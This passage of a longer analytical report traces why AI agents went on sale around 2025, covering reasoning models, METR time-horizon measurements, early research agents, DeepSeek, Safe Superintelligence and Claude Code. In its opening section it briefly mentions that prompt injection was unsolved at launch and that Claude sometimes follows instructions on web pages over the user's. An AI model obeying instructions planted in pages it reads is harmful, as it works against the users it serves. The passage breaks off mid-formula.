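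Zaremba's complaint suggests how Anthropic's launch could have made OpenAI's easier. He evidently thought the public would judge OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic for releasing an unsafe agent. Once Anthropic, known for its caution, had released an agent with a known weakness, OpenAI could do the same with less risk to its reputation, especially if it added more safeguards. However, nobody at OpenAI is on record as having reasoned this way.

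OpenAI waited to release Operator until it had a more accurate agent and several extra layers of protection. If Anthropic had simply lowered the bar, OpenAI might have released Operator in November with a warning and a list of precautions. Anthropic's example could have affected OpenAI's willingness to launch with prompt injection unsolved, but OpenAI's standards for accuracy and safeguards were higher than Anthropic's.

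In mid-2026, Anthropic still warned developers in *Computer use tool* that Claude sometimes follows instructions on web pages even when they conflict with the user's. A company that wanted to sell an agent that operates a computer couldn't realistically wait for a full solution to this problem. OpenAI therefore had to choose a tolerable level of risk, and competition could influence that choice without anyone deciding to ignore safety.

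Both companies also gave reasons for launching early that were unrelated to competition. OpenAI wanted to learn from real use. Anthropic, which grades its models by how dangerous they could be, argued that it was better to introduce computer use while those grades were still low than to add it later to a more dangerous model. That is a sensible reason to test early, but it doesn't determine how many people should take part. Google was also learning from outside users in December 2024, but it limited Mariner to a small group of testers and a browser extension that could act in only one tab. Showing Mariner without selling it let Google compete at much less risk to the public.

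Perplexity launched its assistant hours before Operator on the same day, but the timing is weaker evidence of competition than it looks. Perplexity can't have built the assistant in response to Operator's release. It could have moved its announcement, because The Information had reported a day earlier that Operator was due that week, but a coincidence is just as plausible.

Investors also gave OpenAI a reason to hurry. To have any chance of meeting its 2025 forecast for agent revenue, it needed to start selling an agent early in the year, whether or not Anthropic had already released one.

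## How reasoning models made agents workable

Researchers had been trying to build software that operates a computer since at least 2016, but for years it failed too often to sell. According to the capability explanation, reasoning models made it reliable enough. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Within ten months, the company had used the same training method to build deep research, which searches the web and writes reports with citations, and then ChatGPT Agent.

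### Why long tasks went wrong

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing a 20-step task is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 82%.

The same arithmetic gives the length of task a model can manage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model that gets each step right with probability *p* can complete tasks of about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with a success rate of *s*. The last column of the table uses a success rate of 50%.

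| Accuracy per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Length finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | under 0.01% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 90% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |

Someone asking a chatbot single questions would hardly notice its accuracy rising from 99% to 99.5%, but the same improvement at each step of an agent's work doubles the length of task it can finish. Agents can therefore become useful quite quickly while the models behind them improve gradually. Even 99% accuracy per step is low for real work on a screen. At that rate, Operator would finish the 152-step grammar quiz from OpenAI's demonstration about one time in five.

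An agent that clicks the wrong link can often go back, but the formula doesn't account for such repairs. If an agent with 95% accuracy notices and repairs four out of five of its mistakes, only 1% of its steps leave an unrepaired mistake, and its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Some mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be undone.

The formula also assumes constant accuracy, but Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy falls over successive turns. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the number and add it to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time, yet within 15 turns even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models got later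 turns wrong more often as the number of inserted errors rose. They suspect this happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and after a series of mistakes another mistake is a likely continuation.

Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning models did not. Without writing out intermediate steps, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four additions in a single turn. The reasoning version, R1, managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed over 2,100. The task is artificial because the researchers supplied the plan and all the facts. It tests whether a model can keep going without making mistakes, and is weak evidence of its judgement.

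More realistic evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read transcripts of failed attempts at software tasks. In 12 of 31 failures, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, whereas o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early or submitting unchecked work, compared with a quarter of GPT-4's, though the tasks o1 failed were harder.

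Agents had begun to recover from mistakes before reasoning models arrived. Kwa and colleagues noticed the improvement from GPT-4o onward, and describe how the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote a file from scratch after several failed attempts to patch it. Neither was a reasoning model, and Anthropic's first computer-use agent ran on that version of Claude. Reasoning made agents much better at recovering, but a company could sell an agent without it.

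### From maths competitions to o1

Hunter Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on MathGen, a team that was teaching models to solve high-school maths competition problems. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*, published in August 2025, traces the company's agents back to this team. MathGen's work had no obvious product, and colleagues launched ChatGPT while it was under way.

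Maths suits reinforcement learning because a program can check each attempt against the correct answer and reward the correct ones. Over many problems, the model learns habits that lead to correct answers, including checking its own work. OpenAI researchers told The Decoder that hard maths forces a model to find and fix its own errors, a skill they hoped to transfer to other fields.

Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. A model that gets 60% of steps right would solve a 20-step problem about once in 27,000 attempts, while one that gets 80% right would solve it about once in 87. o1 therefore depended on the years OpenAI had spent training models to predict text, even though those models were poor at maths.

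OpenAI's breakthrough came in 2023, under the code names "Q*" and later "Strawberry". Its researchers combined a language model with reinforcement learning and gave it extra computing time to work through a problem before answering. None of these techniques was new. El Kishky, one of the researchers, told TechCrunch that the model "would notice mistakes and backtrack."

Shortly afterwards OpenAI set up a team called "Agents" under the researcher Daniel Selsam. The company did not yet distinguish between reasoning models and agents, according to TechCrunch. It wanted systems that could complete complex tasks, and the team's work became part of the o1 project. Agents were therefore an early goal of the research, well before OpenAI gave investors a revenue forecast for them.

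Lightman said that "everything in research is bottom up" at OpenAI, and that the company backed o1 once his colleagues had shown it evidence. Some former employees credited the company's focus on building the smartest possible model when rivals had to think about products. If these accounts are right, they strongly support the capability explanation. But researchers have reason to prefer a story in which the best idea wins, and OpenAI's leaders were not neutral judges of the evidence. At the company's first developer conference, in November 2023, Altman said the benefits of agents would be "tremendous". A chief executive who already wanted agents would have been quick to fund research that seemed likely to produce them.

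Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI used the same order of research in a five-level scale of progress: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. OpenAI placed itself at the first level and close to the second, and described agents as systems that could spend days acting on a user's behalf. It therefore expected agents to follow reasoning before it had a reasoning model to sell; it released o1 two months later. But OpenAI also planned to show the scale to investors, which gave it a reason to present a saleable product as the next step.

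### Practising with a browser and a terminal

Deep research came out in February 2025, two weeks after Operator. Three or four researchers worked on it for most of its development, according to the ChatGPT Agent team's interview with Sequoia Capital. They gave the model a text browser and the ability to run Python code. For ChatGPT Agent, they merged with the Operator team and put its visual browser on the same virtual machine as their own tools, so a file downloaded with one tool was available to the others.

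Edward Sun, who worked on ChatGPT Agent, said the team trained it with the same technique as o1. They gave the model hard tasks that required its tools and rewarded it for completing them correctly and efficiently, without telling it which tool to use when. When asked to find a restaurant and book a table, it might read reviews in the text browser, which is faster, then switch to the visual browser to look at photos of the food and check which times are free.

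Developers had previously built mostly fixed workflows, in which an unforeseen failure at one step carried through to later steps. An agent trained by reinforcement learning practises the whole task, including recovering from failures. Josh Tobin of OpenAI described this change in a May 2025 interview, and TWIML AI's *How OpenAI Builds AI Agents That Think and Act with Josh Tobin* (2025) summarizes its main benefit as easier recovery from failures.

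Sun thought the team could reliably improve the model on any task as long as they could grade the result. His colleague Isa Fulford added that this takes very little data compared with the text a language model first learns from. But as with maths, the model has to manage the basics first. Casey Chu, who had worked on Operator, said his team had spent two or three years getting a model to understand web pages well enough for the method to work.

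OpenAI had tried to train agents to use a mouse and keyboard as early as 2017, in a project called World of Bits. When asked what had changed since then, Chu spoke of "the scale catching up to our ambition" and guessed that the newer agent had used something like 100,000 times as much computing power. Investors had paid for that computing power.

### Measuring agents in hours of human work

Kwa and colleagues at METR designed their March 2025 study to compare models of very different ability on one scale. They used 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest task, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and each AI agent then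 tried each task about eight times.

For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve:

chance of success = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%, so the agent succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*. This makes *h* the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do. The agent usually finishes faster than a person would.

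Time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford noticed that these results roughly fit the compounding-error model, with minutes of human work in place of steps. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Doubling the length of the task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

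In Ord's model, an agent's time horizon at 99% reliability is about one-seventieth of its horizon at 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Under Ord's model, GPT-5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about two minutes. Customers who want to hand over a job without checking it care about the 99% horizon, which helps explain how ChatGPT Agent could lose most of its users in a year when the 50% horizons METR measured were rising steeply.

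GPT-5's results also show a limit of the compounding-error model. METR runs each task six times, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them and failed on every attempt at about another third. If each attempt were a separate coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have six identical results. GPT-5 therefore often failed because it couldn't do something the task required, and better checking of its own work would have helped only with its other failures.

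A time horizon of an hour is also less than it sounds. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix some problems in METR's own code and found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Agents' results matched the contractors' times better than the staff's. Three AI models failed in all of about 30 attempts to add simple comments to ten files, a job that took a maintainer under five minutes. A company that replaced an experienced employee with an agent would lose the employee's familiarity with the work.

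### Was 2025 a break in the trend?

METR's chart shows faster progress in 2025, but not the very large jump we would expect if reasoning models had suddenly made agents possible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the time horizon's doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, which made progress around 50% faster than usual. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that a big increase in reinforcement learning might take the time horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was little more than two hours.

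Agents improved faster over the rest of the year. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could complete tasks of about five hours half the time. The full version of o1, released almost a year earlier, had reached 39 minutes. If horizons had kept doubling every 207 days from there, the best model of November 2025 would have reached about two hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in between.

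Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to take the gains of 2025 more seriously than those just before them. He reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models had passed the easier range by the time o1 reached 39 minutes, and almost all of the progress in 2025 was in the harder one.

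The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. It also found that a consistent bias in those times could more than double or halve the horizons.

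On this evidence, progress was faster in 2025, but it had probably begun to speed up in 2024. Models still crossed an important threshold in 2025. Kwa and colleagues judged that the shortest tasks that could stand alone as economically useful projects take about an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025, and o3's was well over an hour in April. An executive who had watched models improve through 2024 therefore had a sound technical reason to name 2025 as the year of agents. This is the best support for the view that capability explains the date.

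The threshold depends on how much failure a customer accepts. Ord calculated that, at the old rate of progress, agents that succeeded at a task half the time would take another 14 months to succeed 80% of the time. Counting from February 2025, they would have reached 80% on hour-long tasks in about April 2026, the year large companies began to scale agents in significant numbers.

A clearer break may have come around October 2025, when companies had already been selling agents for a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since then as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

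In May 2026, METR warned on its public page that time-horizon readings above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful.

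### How much of the capability companies bought

To teach an agent office work, a developer needs practice environments, such as a working copy of a sales database with a list of tasks and a program that checks whether the agent has updated the right records. For coding, the developer can use a software project and the tests that the finished code must pass. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. Running them is also expensive. Sun said OpenAI had set up hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once to train ChatGPT Agent, and that training sometimes failed under the strain.

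The training method came out of maths research, but the ChatGPT Agent team decided what people should be able to do with the product and worked backwards to the training. Fulford said they had put a lot of effort into spreadsheets and data analysis and had trained the model to make slide decks. A team member who studied what people typed into Operator found that many requests combined research with a purchase, such as planning a trip and then booking it. This was one reason to merge the two agents.

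Money had less influence over which of these skills the model learned well. OpenAI wanted an agent that could shop and book travel, but in July 2025 Fulford still called picking a date from a calendar the hardest task. Lightman told TechCrunch that agents' weakness on subjective tasks was a data problem and that researchers were still working out how to train on results that are hard to check. His colleague Noam Brown said OpenAI had new techniques for this. More than a year later, METR still found models weaker at judgement than at coding.

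In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found a similar gap inside the AI companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's work were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own research and 41 times as long as those Google measured. Both companies had strong reasons to want agents that could do their staff's work, and plenty of money to spend on them.

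Maths is a better test than coding of whether money or checkability mattered more to models' progress. Code is easy to test, but programmers' employers also pay well for help with it, so either could explain the progress there. Maths is just as easy to check but has few paying customers, and models improved at it very quickly. In 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The MathGen team had begun preparing only a few months before the contest, in what one member described to Scientific American as "a mad dash". A gold medal impresses investors, so the work had some commercial value. Still, models improved fastest on tasks where a computer could mark the answers, whether or not those tasks had paying customers.

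### When bigger models stopped being enough

Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training them on more text with more computing power. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. TechCrunch later wrote that several leading developers had seen diminishing returns by then, and that much of the field's momentum had since come from reasoning models.

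This was a commercial problem as well as a technical one for companies that had raised billions on the promise that larger models would be better. Reasoning models gave them two other ways to turn computing power into better results. They could use more of it for reinforcement learning, or let the model work longer on each request. Agents offered a new source of sales as well as progress, because customers who pay by usage are charged for every extra step.

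A company whose chatbot improved from 99% to 99.5% accuracy would have little to announce, but the error rate would have halved, so its agent could do tasks twice as long. Sinha and colleagues use this reasoning to argue for continued spending on larger models, and they say that tests made up of short questions can give an illusion of slowing progress. The argument is convenient for anyone raising money, but its arithmetic is sound, and an executive could have believed it sincerely.

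The slowdown came too late to have started the work. MathGen was training models on maths problems in 2022, OpenAI formed its Agents team soon after the 2023 breakthrough, and the five-level scale was four months old when the first reports about Orion appeared. OpenAI's leaders may have known of disappointing results before journalists did, but probably not a year before. The slowdown better explains why companies that already had a promising method then moved money and staff into it and made agents the centre of their plans for 2025.

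## Agents built without revenue targets

In December 2016, when OpenAI was a nonprofit research lab with nothing to sell, it released software for training agents to use a web browser. University researchers and hobbyists also built agents years before Operator. The capability explanation predicts these early efforts. If agents were the next thing the technology allowed, people under little commercial pressure should have wanted them too, and their attempts should have started to work as models improved.

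### Universe and World of Bits

OpenAI's Universe software gave an agent the pixels of a screen and a virtual keyboard and mouse, much as Operator did eight years later. *Universe* (2016) announced a thousand environments, most of them simple Flash games, along with 80 small browser tasks called Mini World of Bits. The easiest task was to click a particular button, and one of the hardest was to reply to a contact in a simulated email program. The researchers had also begun work on real websites, using saved copies of booking pages where an agent had to search for a given flight. They hoped later agents would manage people's email and calendars, or do paid piecework on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

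OpenAI's stated motive was scientific. It wanted a single agent that carried its experience from one task to the next, whereas AlphaGo could beat anyone at Go but do nothing else. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told MIT Technology Review that the most important product of Universe would be general-purpose algorithms, which others could apply to robotics or language. Jack Clark, also at OpenAI, wrote in *Issue 19* (Clark, 2016) that environments and computing power were becoming AI's "new strategic battleground". Nine years later, Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, was discussing spending a billion dollars on environments.

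Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the browser tasks, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that he had always been suspicious of games as a route to general intelligence and had wanted "something like an accountant" that could do knowledge work. The idea of an agent as an office worker was therefore already present at OpenAI when donations funded the lab.

Karpathy also said the project was "extremely early". He blamed sparse rewards, according to piyushsatti's online notes on the interview. An agent trained by reinforcement learning from scratch begins by clicking at random. Suppose a page has 20 things to click and the task requires the right five in the right order. Random clicking succeeds once in 20^5 attempts, or 3.2 million, and until then the agent gets no reward to learn from. In the video game Pong, by contrast, someone scores every few seconds. OpenAI's agent learned a sped-up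 version of Pong in an hour and won by 17 points, while humans playing at that speed lost by 11.

The researchers got the agent to complete some of the browser tasks by training it to imitate recordings of people. But because it was trained only on pixels and clicks, it didn't know what a departure date was, as a person would even without having seen a booking page. Karpathy and colleagues at Stanford and OpenAI published a fuller research project, World of Bits, in 2017. Its agents completed some web tasks but scored low compared with people, as *User-Like Bots for Cognitive Automation* (2023) noted in a survey of such systems. OpenAI later retired Universe and directed its users to a library of old console games.

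Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, DeepMind Release Software Platforms To Train AI To Simulate Human Skills* described OpenAI's release of Universe as part of a nonprofit's effort to spread AI widely. Universe did not fail for lack of a sales plan, which would not have taught an agent to read.

### From WebGPT to SWE-agent

Language models gave agents knowledge that earlier ones had lacked. In December 2021 Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web. It received pages as plain text and used a few commands, such as searching, following a link, scrolling and saving a quotation. The team trained it to imitate people doing the same task, then used a second model, trained on people's preferences between answers, to pick the best of many attempts. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators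 56% of the time.

When OpenAI built WebGPT, it already had a for-profit arm and a billion dollars from Microsoft, so WebGPT is a weaker example of an agent built without revenue targets than Universe. Still, the team's stated aim was to produce accurate answers that a person could check against sources, and OpenAI didn't sell WebGPT.

In October 2022, Shunyu Yao of Princeton and colleagues there and at Google published ReAct, which required no training. They gave a language model one or two worked examples in which short written thoughts alternated with actions, and the model continued the pattern. When asked to find and buy a product matching a description in a simulated online shop, it succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 30% without the written thoughts, 29% for systems trained specifically on the shop, and about 60% for human experts. ReAct needed one example, whereas World of Bits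 had needed demonstrations or huge numbers of trials to learn a website.

Building an agent was easy enough for a hobbyist. Toran Bruce Richards, a video game developer, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. A user typed in a goal, and the program had GPT-4 split it into smaller tasks, carry them out with a web search and a few other tools, and decide what to do next. Within weeks, more than 100,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub. It often repeated the same steps without finishing the task, and the user paid OpenAI for each repetition. AutoGPT started as a hobby, but in October 2023 it raised $12 million from venture investors.

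SWE-agent, from a Princeton group that again included Yao, was more useful. It was tested on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems that users had reported in open-source software. A solution counts only if the repaired program passes its tests. In April 2024, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the problems with GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 3.8% for the best earlier system without an agent loop. Three weeks before, the venture-backed start-up Cognition had announced a slightly higher score, 13.9%, for its coding agent Devin on a sample of the same problems.

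The Princeton researchers had designed special commands for the model, including a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time and an editor that rejected edits with syntax errors. On a smaller set of problems, the model solved 18% with these commands and 11% with an ordinary command line. In 2025 the group released a version with about 100 lines of code that used the ordinary command line again. With a newer model, it solved 65% of a subset that people had checked for fairness. The subset is easier, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but nearly all of the improvement must have come from the model, because the researchers had removed most of what they had built around it.

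These projects show that building an agent cost little once a suitable model existed, but they don't show that the model would have existed without investors. Google had trained the main model in the ReAct experiments, and AutoGPT and SWE-agent paid to use OpenAI's models.

### Adept had the investors

Adept was founded in 2022 to build models that operate software for users, a plan OpenAI and Anthropic would follow two years later. Its founders included David Luan, a former head of engineering at OpenAI, and two inventors of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. In September 2022, the company demonstrated ACT-1, a model that worked inside a browser. A user could ask it in a sentence to find a house within a budget or log a phone call in Salesforce, and it would click and type through the steps. Venture investors put $65 million into Adept in 2022 and $350 million in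 2023.

Adept's investors never got a lasting product. In June 2024 Luan and much of his team left for Amazon, which also licensed Adept's technology. Investors' enthusiasm was not enough to produce an agent, or Adept would probably have had one on the market well before OpenAI. It gave up four months before Anthropic released computer use, when agents working from screenshots alone still failed more than nine in ten OSWorld tasks.

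Adept explained the deal by saying that carrying on would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money for its own models. Its $415 million was a lot for a start-up with no product, but OpenAI raised 16 times as much in a single round that October. Adept may have failed because the technology was not ready, or because it could not afford the models that would have made it ready. Either way, investor demand was not enough to produce an agent. Amazon released a browser agent from Luan's new lab in March 2025, by which time several other companies had one.

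### DeepSeek's turn to agents

DeepSeek is the best example from the boom itself, because it trained its own models and had no outside investors. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, its money came from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In August 2025 DeepSeek introduced its V3.1 model as "our first step toward the agent era". It had trained the model further on tool use and multi-step tasks, and reported better results on tests of programming and terminal work.

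The announcement gave no reason for the change of direction, but Liang has described his general aims. The Decoder reports that he told investors in 2026 that he put basic research and artificial general intelligence ahead of short-term profit, and that he would keep releasing open models. Jiang and Chen report in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* that he repeated this to investors several times. His earlier conduct was consistent with these aims, as he had paid DeepSeek's bills for three years and given away its models.

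DeepSeek still cared about customers. V3.1 accepted requests in Anthropic's format, so a programmer could run a tool written for Claude on DeepSeek's cheaper model with few changes, which was a sensible way to win business from a rival. DeepSeek also supplied sample instructions for a coding agent, a Python agent and a search agent. Willison, in *DeepSeek 3.1*, took this as more evidence that the leading developers had settled on the same three patterns. By August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were already selling such agents, and DeepSeek could see which ones worked. Its choice is therefore weaker evidence of what a developer would build without outside influence than the same choice would have been in 2023.

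DeepSeek has since continued its work on agents. V3.2, released in December 2025, came with a method for generating practice tasks across more than 1,800 artificial environments. V4 followed in April 2026, and the company now offers Harness, an open-source application for running agents.

These agents became expensive for Liang to finance alone. In June 2026 DeepSeek took outside money for the first time, raising more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). The Information reported that the company did so because it was alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Sacra also connects the fundraising with the rising cost of computing and the move towards agents. Liang supplied about 40% of the money, according to Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale*. The other investors had to accept a five-year lock-up and no votes, except for China's state AI fund, which kept its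 voting rights. A government that wants a national champion can put as much pressure on a company as a venture capitalist can, though probably for different things.

The order of events still favours the capability explanation. DeepSeek turned to agents ten months before it had outside shareholders, and agents were part of the reason it needed them. It now faces ordinary commercial pressures. The Information put its annualized revenue at $400 million or more and reported plans for a second round of the same size and a possible listing in Shanghai in 2027. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended that round in July, days after remarks about US-Chinese competition that many people attributed to Liang had spread online.

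### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. He had led the research behind o1, according to SSI's joint announcement with NVIDIA (2026), so he knew well what reasoning models could do for agents. SSI promised to build one product, a safe superintelligence, and nothing before it. On its website, the company describes its work as "insulated from short-term commercial pressures" and free of product cycles.

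SSI kept that promise through the year of agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* reports that it raised the money in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. SSI had no revenue, so it could not have been following anyone's forecast of agent sales. Its investors included Sequoia, which was telling start-ups at the time to sell finished work, so the same firm was willing to fund both agents and a company with no product. Investors evidently didn't force every AI company to build agents, though they were more patient with a famous scientist than they would have been with most founders.

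Little is known about what SSI has been doing instead. It had published no research by late August 2026, according to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心. The fullest account comes from an interview Sutskever gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling that was giving way to a new age of research, and said that models generalize far worse than people do. He compared the kind of system he had in mind to a very bright teenager who knows little but could learn any job.

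A system that learns jobs by doing them is an agent, and a more ambitious one than Operator. Sutskever's disagreement with OpenAI was therefore about how to build such a system and whether to sell products in the meantime. SSI shows that a company could skip the agents of 2025, but not that a lab without customers would prefer a different kind of AI, such as the non-agentic "Scientist AI" that Bengio and his colleagues proposed.

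In July 2026 SSI said it would increase its computing power tenfold with money and chips from Nvidia because its research was now "worth scaling", according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). A month later one of its investors said a first model was about to come out. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported rumours that the model could update itself as it read, and an unsourced estimate that some investors were pressing Sutskever for a product. If the estimate is right, SSI was insulated from this kind of pressure for about two years.

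### Building an agent and selling one

These cases mainly help explain the first of the three things, why anyone built agents at all. Universe matters most because it came before the models worked, before OpenAI had investors, and before there was a successful agent to copy. But there are fewer independent cases than the list suggests. The credits for Universe include Sutskever, Karpathy, and three people who later co-founded Anthropic: Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Clark. Yao worked on both ReAct and SWE-agent and then joined OpenAI. A fairly small circle of researchers had wanted to build agents for years and took that ambition to companies that could pay for it. They also wanted recognition, which can make even a lab with no sales target anxious to publish first.

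These cases explain only a little about why companies chose 2025. Agents built without revenue targets failed in 2016, half worked in 2022 and 2023, and were starting to be useful for programming in 2024, roughly in step with improvements in models. An agent was therefore very unlikely to go on sale in 2018, however much investors had offered. The cases don't show whether companies would have waited until 2026 or 2027 if they had not needed the money.

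These cases have the least to do with how companies sold agents. Karpathy's accountant example shows that researchers could picture an agent as a worker without having a salary budget in mind, but he was describing a goal that nobody was paying for. Researchers can also publish an agent long before anyone could sell it. SWE-agent solved only one problem in eight, but it was a success as research because the best system without an agent loop had solved one in twenty-six. A business that bought it would have had to check eight repairs for each one that worked.

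## Claude Code: from internal tool to main source of growth

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, began as engineer Boris Cherny's side project in September 2024, a few weeks before OpenAI's Kevin Weil forecast that agents would go mainstream in 2025. A programmer tells Claude Code what to change, and it reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Anthropic released it as a research preview in February 2025 and as a full product in May. By February 2026, its annualized revenue was over $2.5 billion.

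### A tool the staff wanted

Cherny wrote in January 2026 that he "had no idea it would grow to be what it is today", according to the online profile *Boris Cherny*. In a talk summarized in Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026), he described a "product overhang", meaning that models could already do far more than existing tools allowed. His prototype took about a month. He built a plain command-line program with no buttons or menus because that was the fastest thing for one person to build, according to *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, a summary of a podcast interview.

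Cherny's first internal post about the tool got two likes. In November Anthropic gave its staff a version they could use every day. According to *The Accidental Revolution*, an online retelling, 20% of the engineers tried it on the first day and half were using it by day five. Those figures may be exaggerated, but Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) describes the same enthusiasm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Cherny whether he was forcing engineers to use the tool.

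The company then debated whether to release Claude Code, which suggests it was not yet part of a sales plan.

Cherny's story has some weaknesses as evidence. He tells it after the product succeeded, when an accidental discovery makes a more appealing story than a plan. His team's job was to find products that the models' abilities made possible, so he was experimenting in a setting where sales mattered. Anthropic had also chosen to focus on coding before he arrived. The podcast summary describes a deliberate progression from coding to tool use to computer use. Fortune (2026) reported a similar roadmap, in which Anthropic would build strong coding ability, try products on technical customers and then extend them to everyone else. Cherny told the magazine that "for us, really, the focus is enterprise".

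Anthropic therefore meant to sell coding ability in some form. But none of these accounts includes a revenue target for Claude Code from before engineers were using it, and in all of them staff were using it months before the first outside customer.

### Coding customers it already had

By December 2024 Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Claude Code was not yet available outside the company. Some of the revenue came from the makers of other coding products, such as Cursor and Replit, who paid to use Claude in them.

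Anthropic could see from its own sales that programmers would pay for its models, which makes the decision to release Claude Code look more commercial than the decision to build it. A company that supplies models to Cursor earns only the fee for the model, and Cursor can switch to a rival's model at any time. Selling its own agent let Anthropic deal with programmers directly, but it also put Anthropic in competition with some of its best customers.

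### Why coding came first

A computer can test code, and programmers keep every earlier version of a project, so they can read an agent's changes before accepting them and reverse a bad one in seconds. An email that an agent sends to the wrong client can't be undone this way. Cherny's colleagues were also the intended users, so they could tell him what was broken the day after he changed the tool.

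Coding agents also use far more paid computation than chatbots, because the model rereads its earlier steps each time. If an agent starts with *s* tokens of code and instructions, adds *a* tokens at each step and takes *n* steps, it processes this many tokens in total:

*n* × *s* + *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

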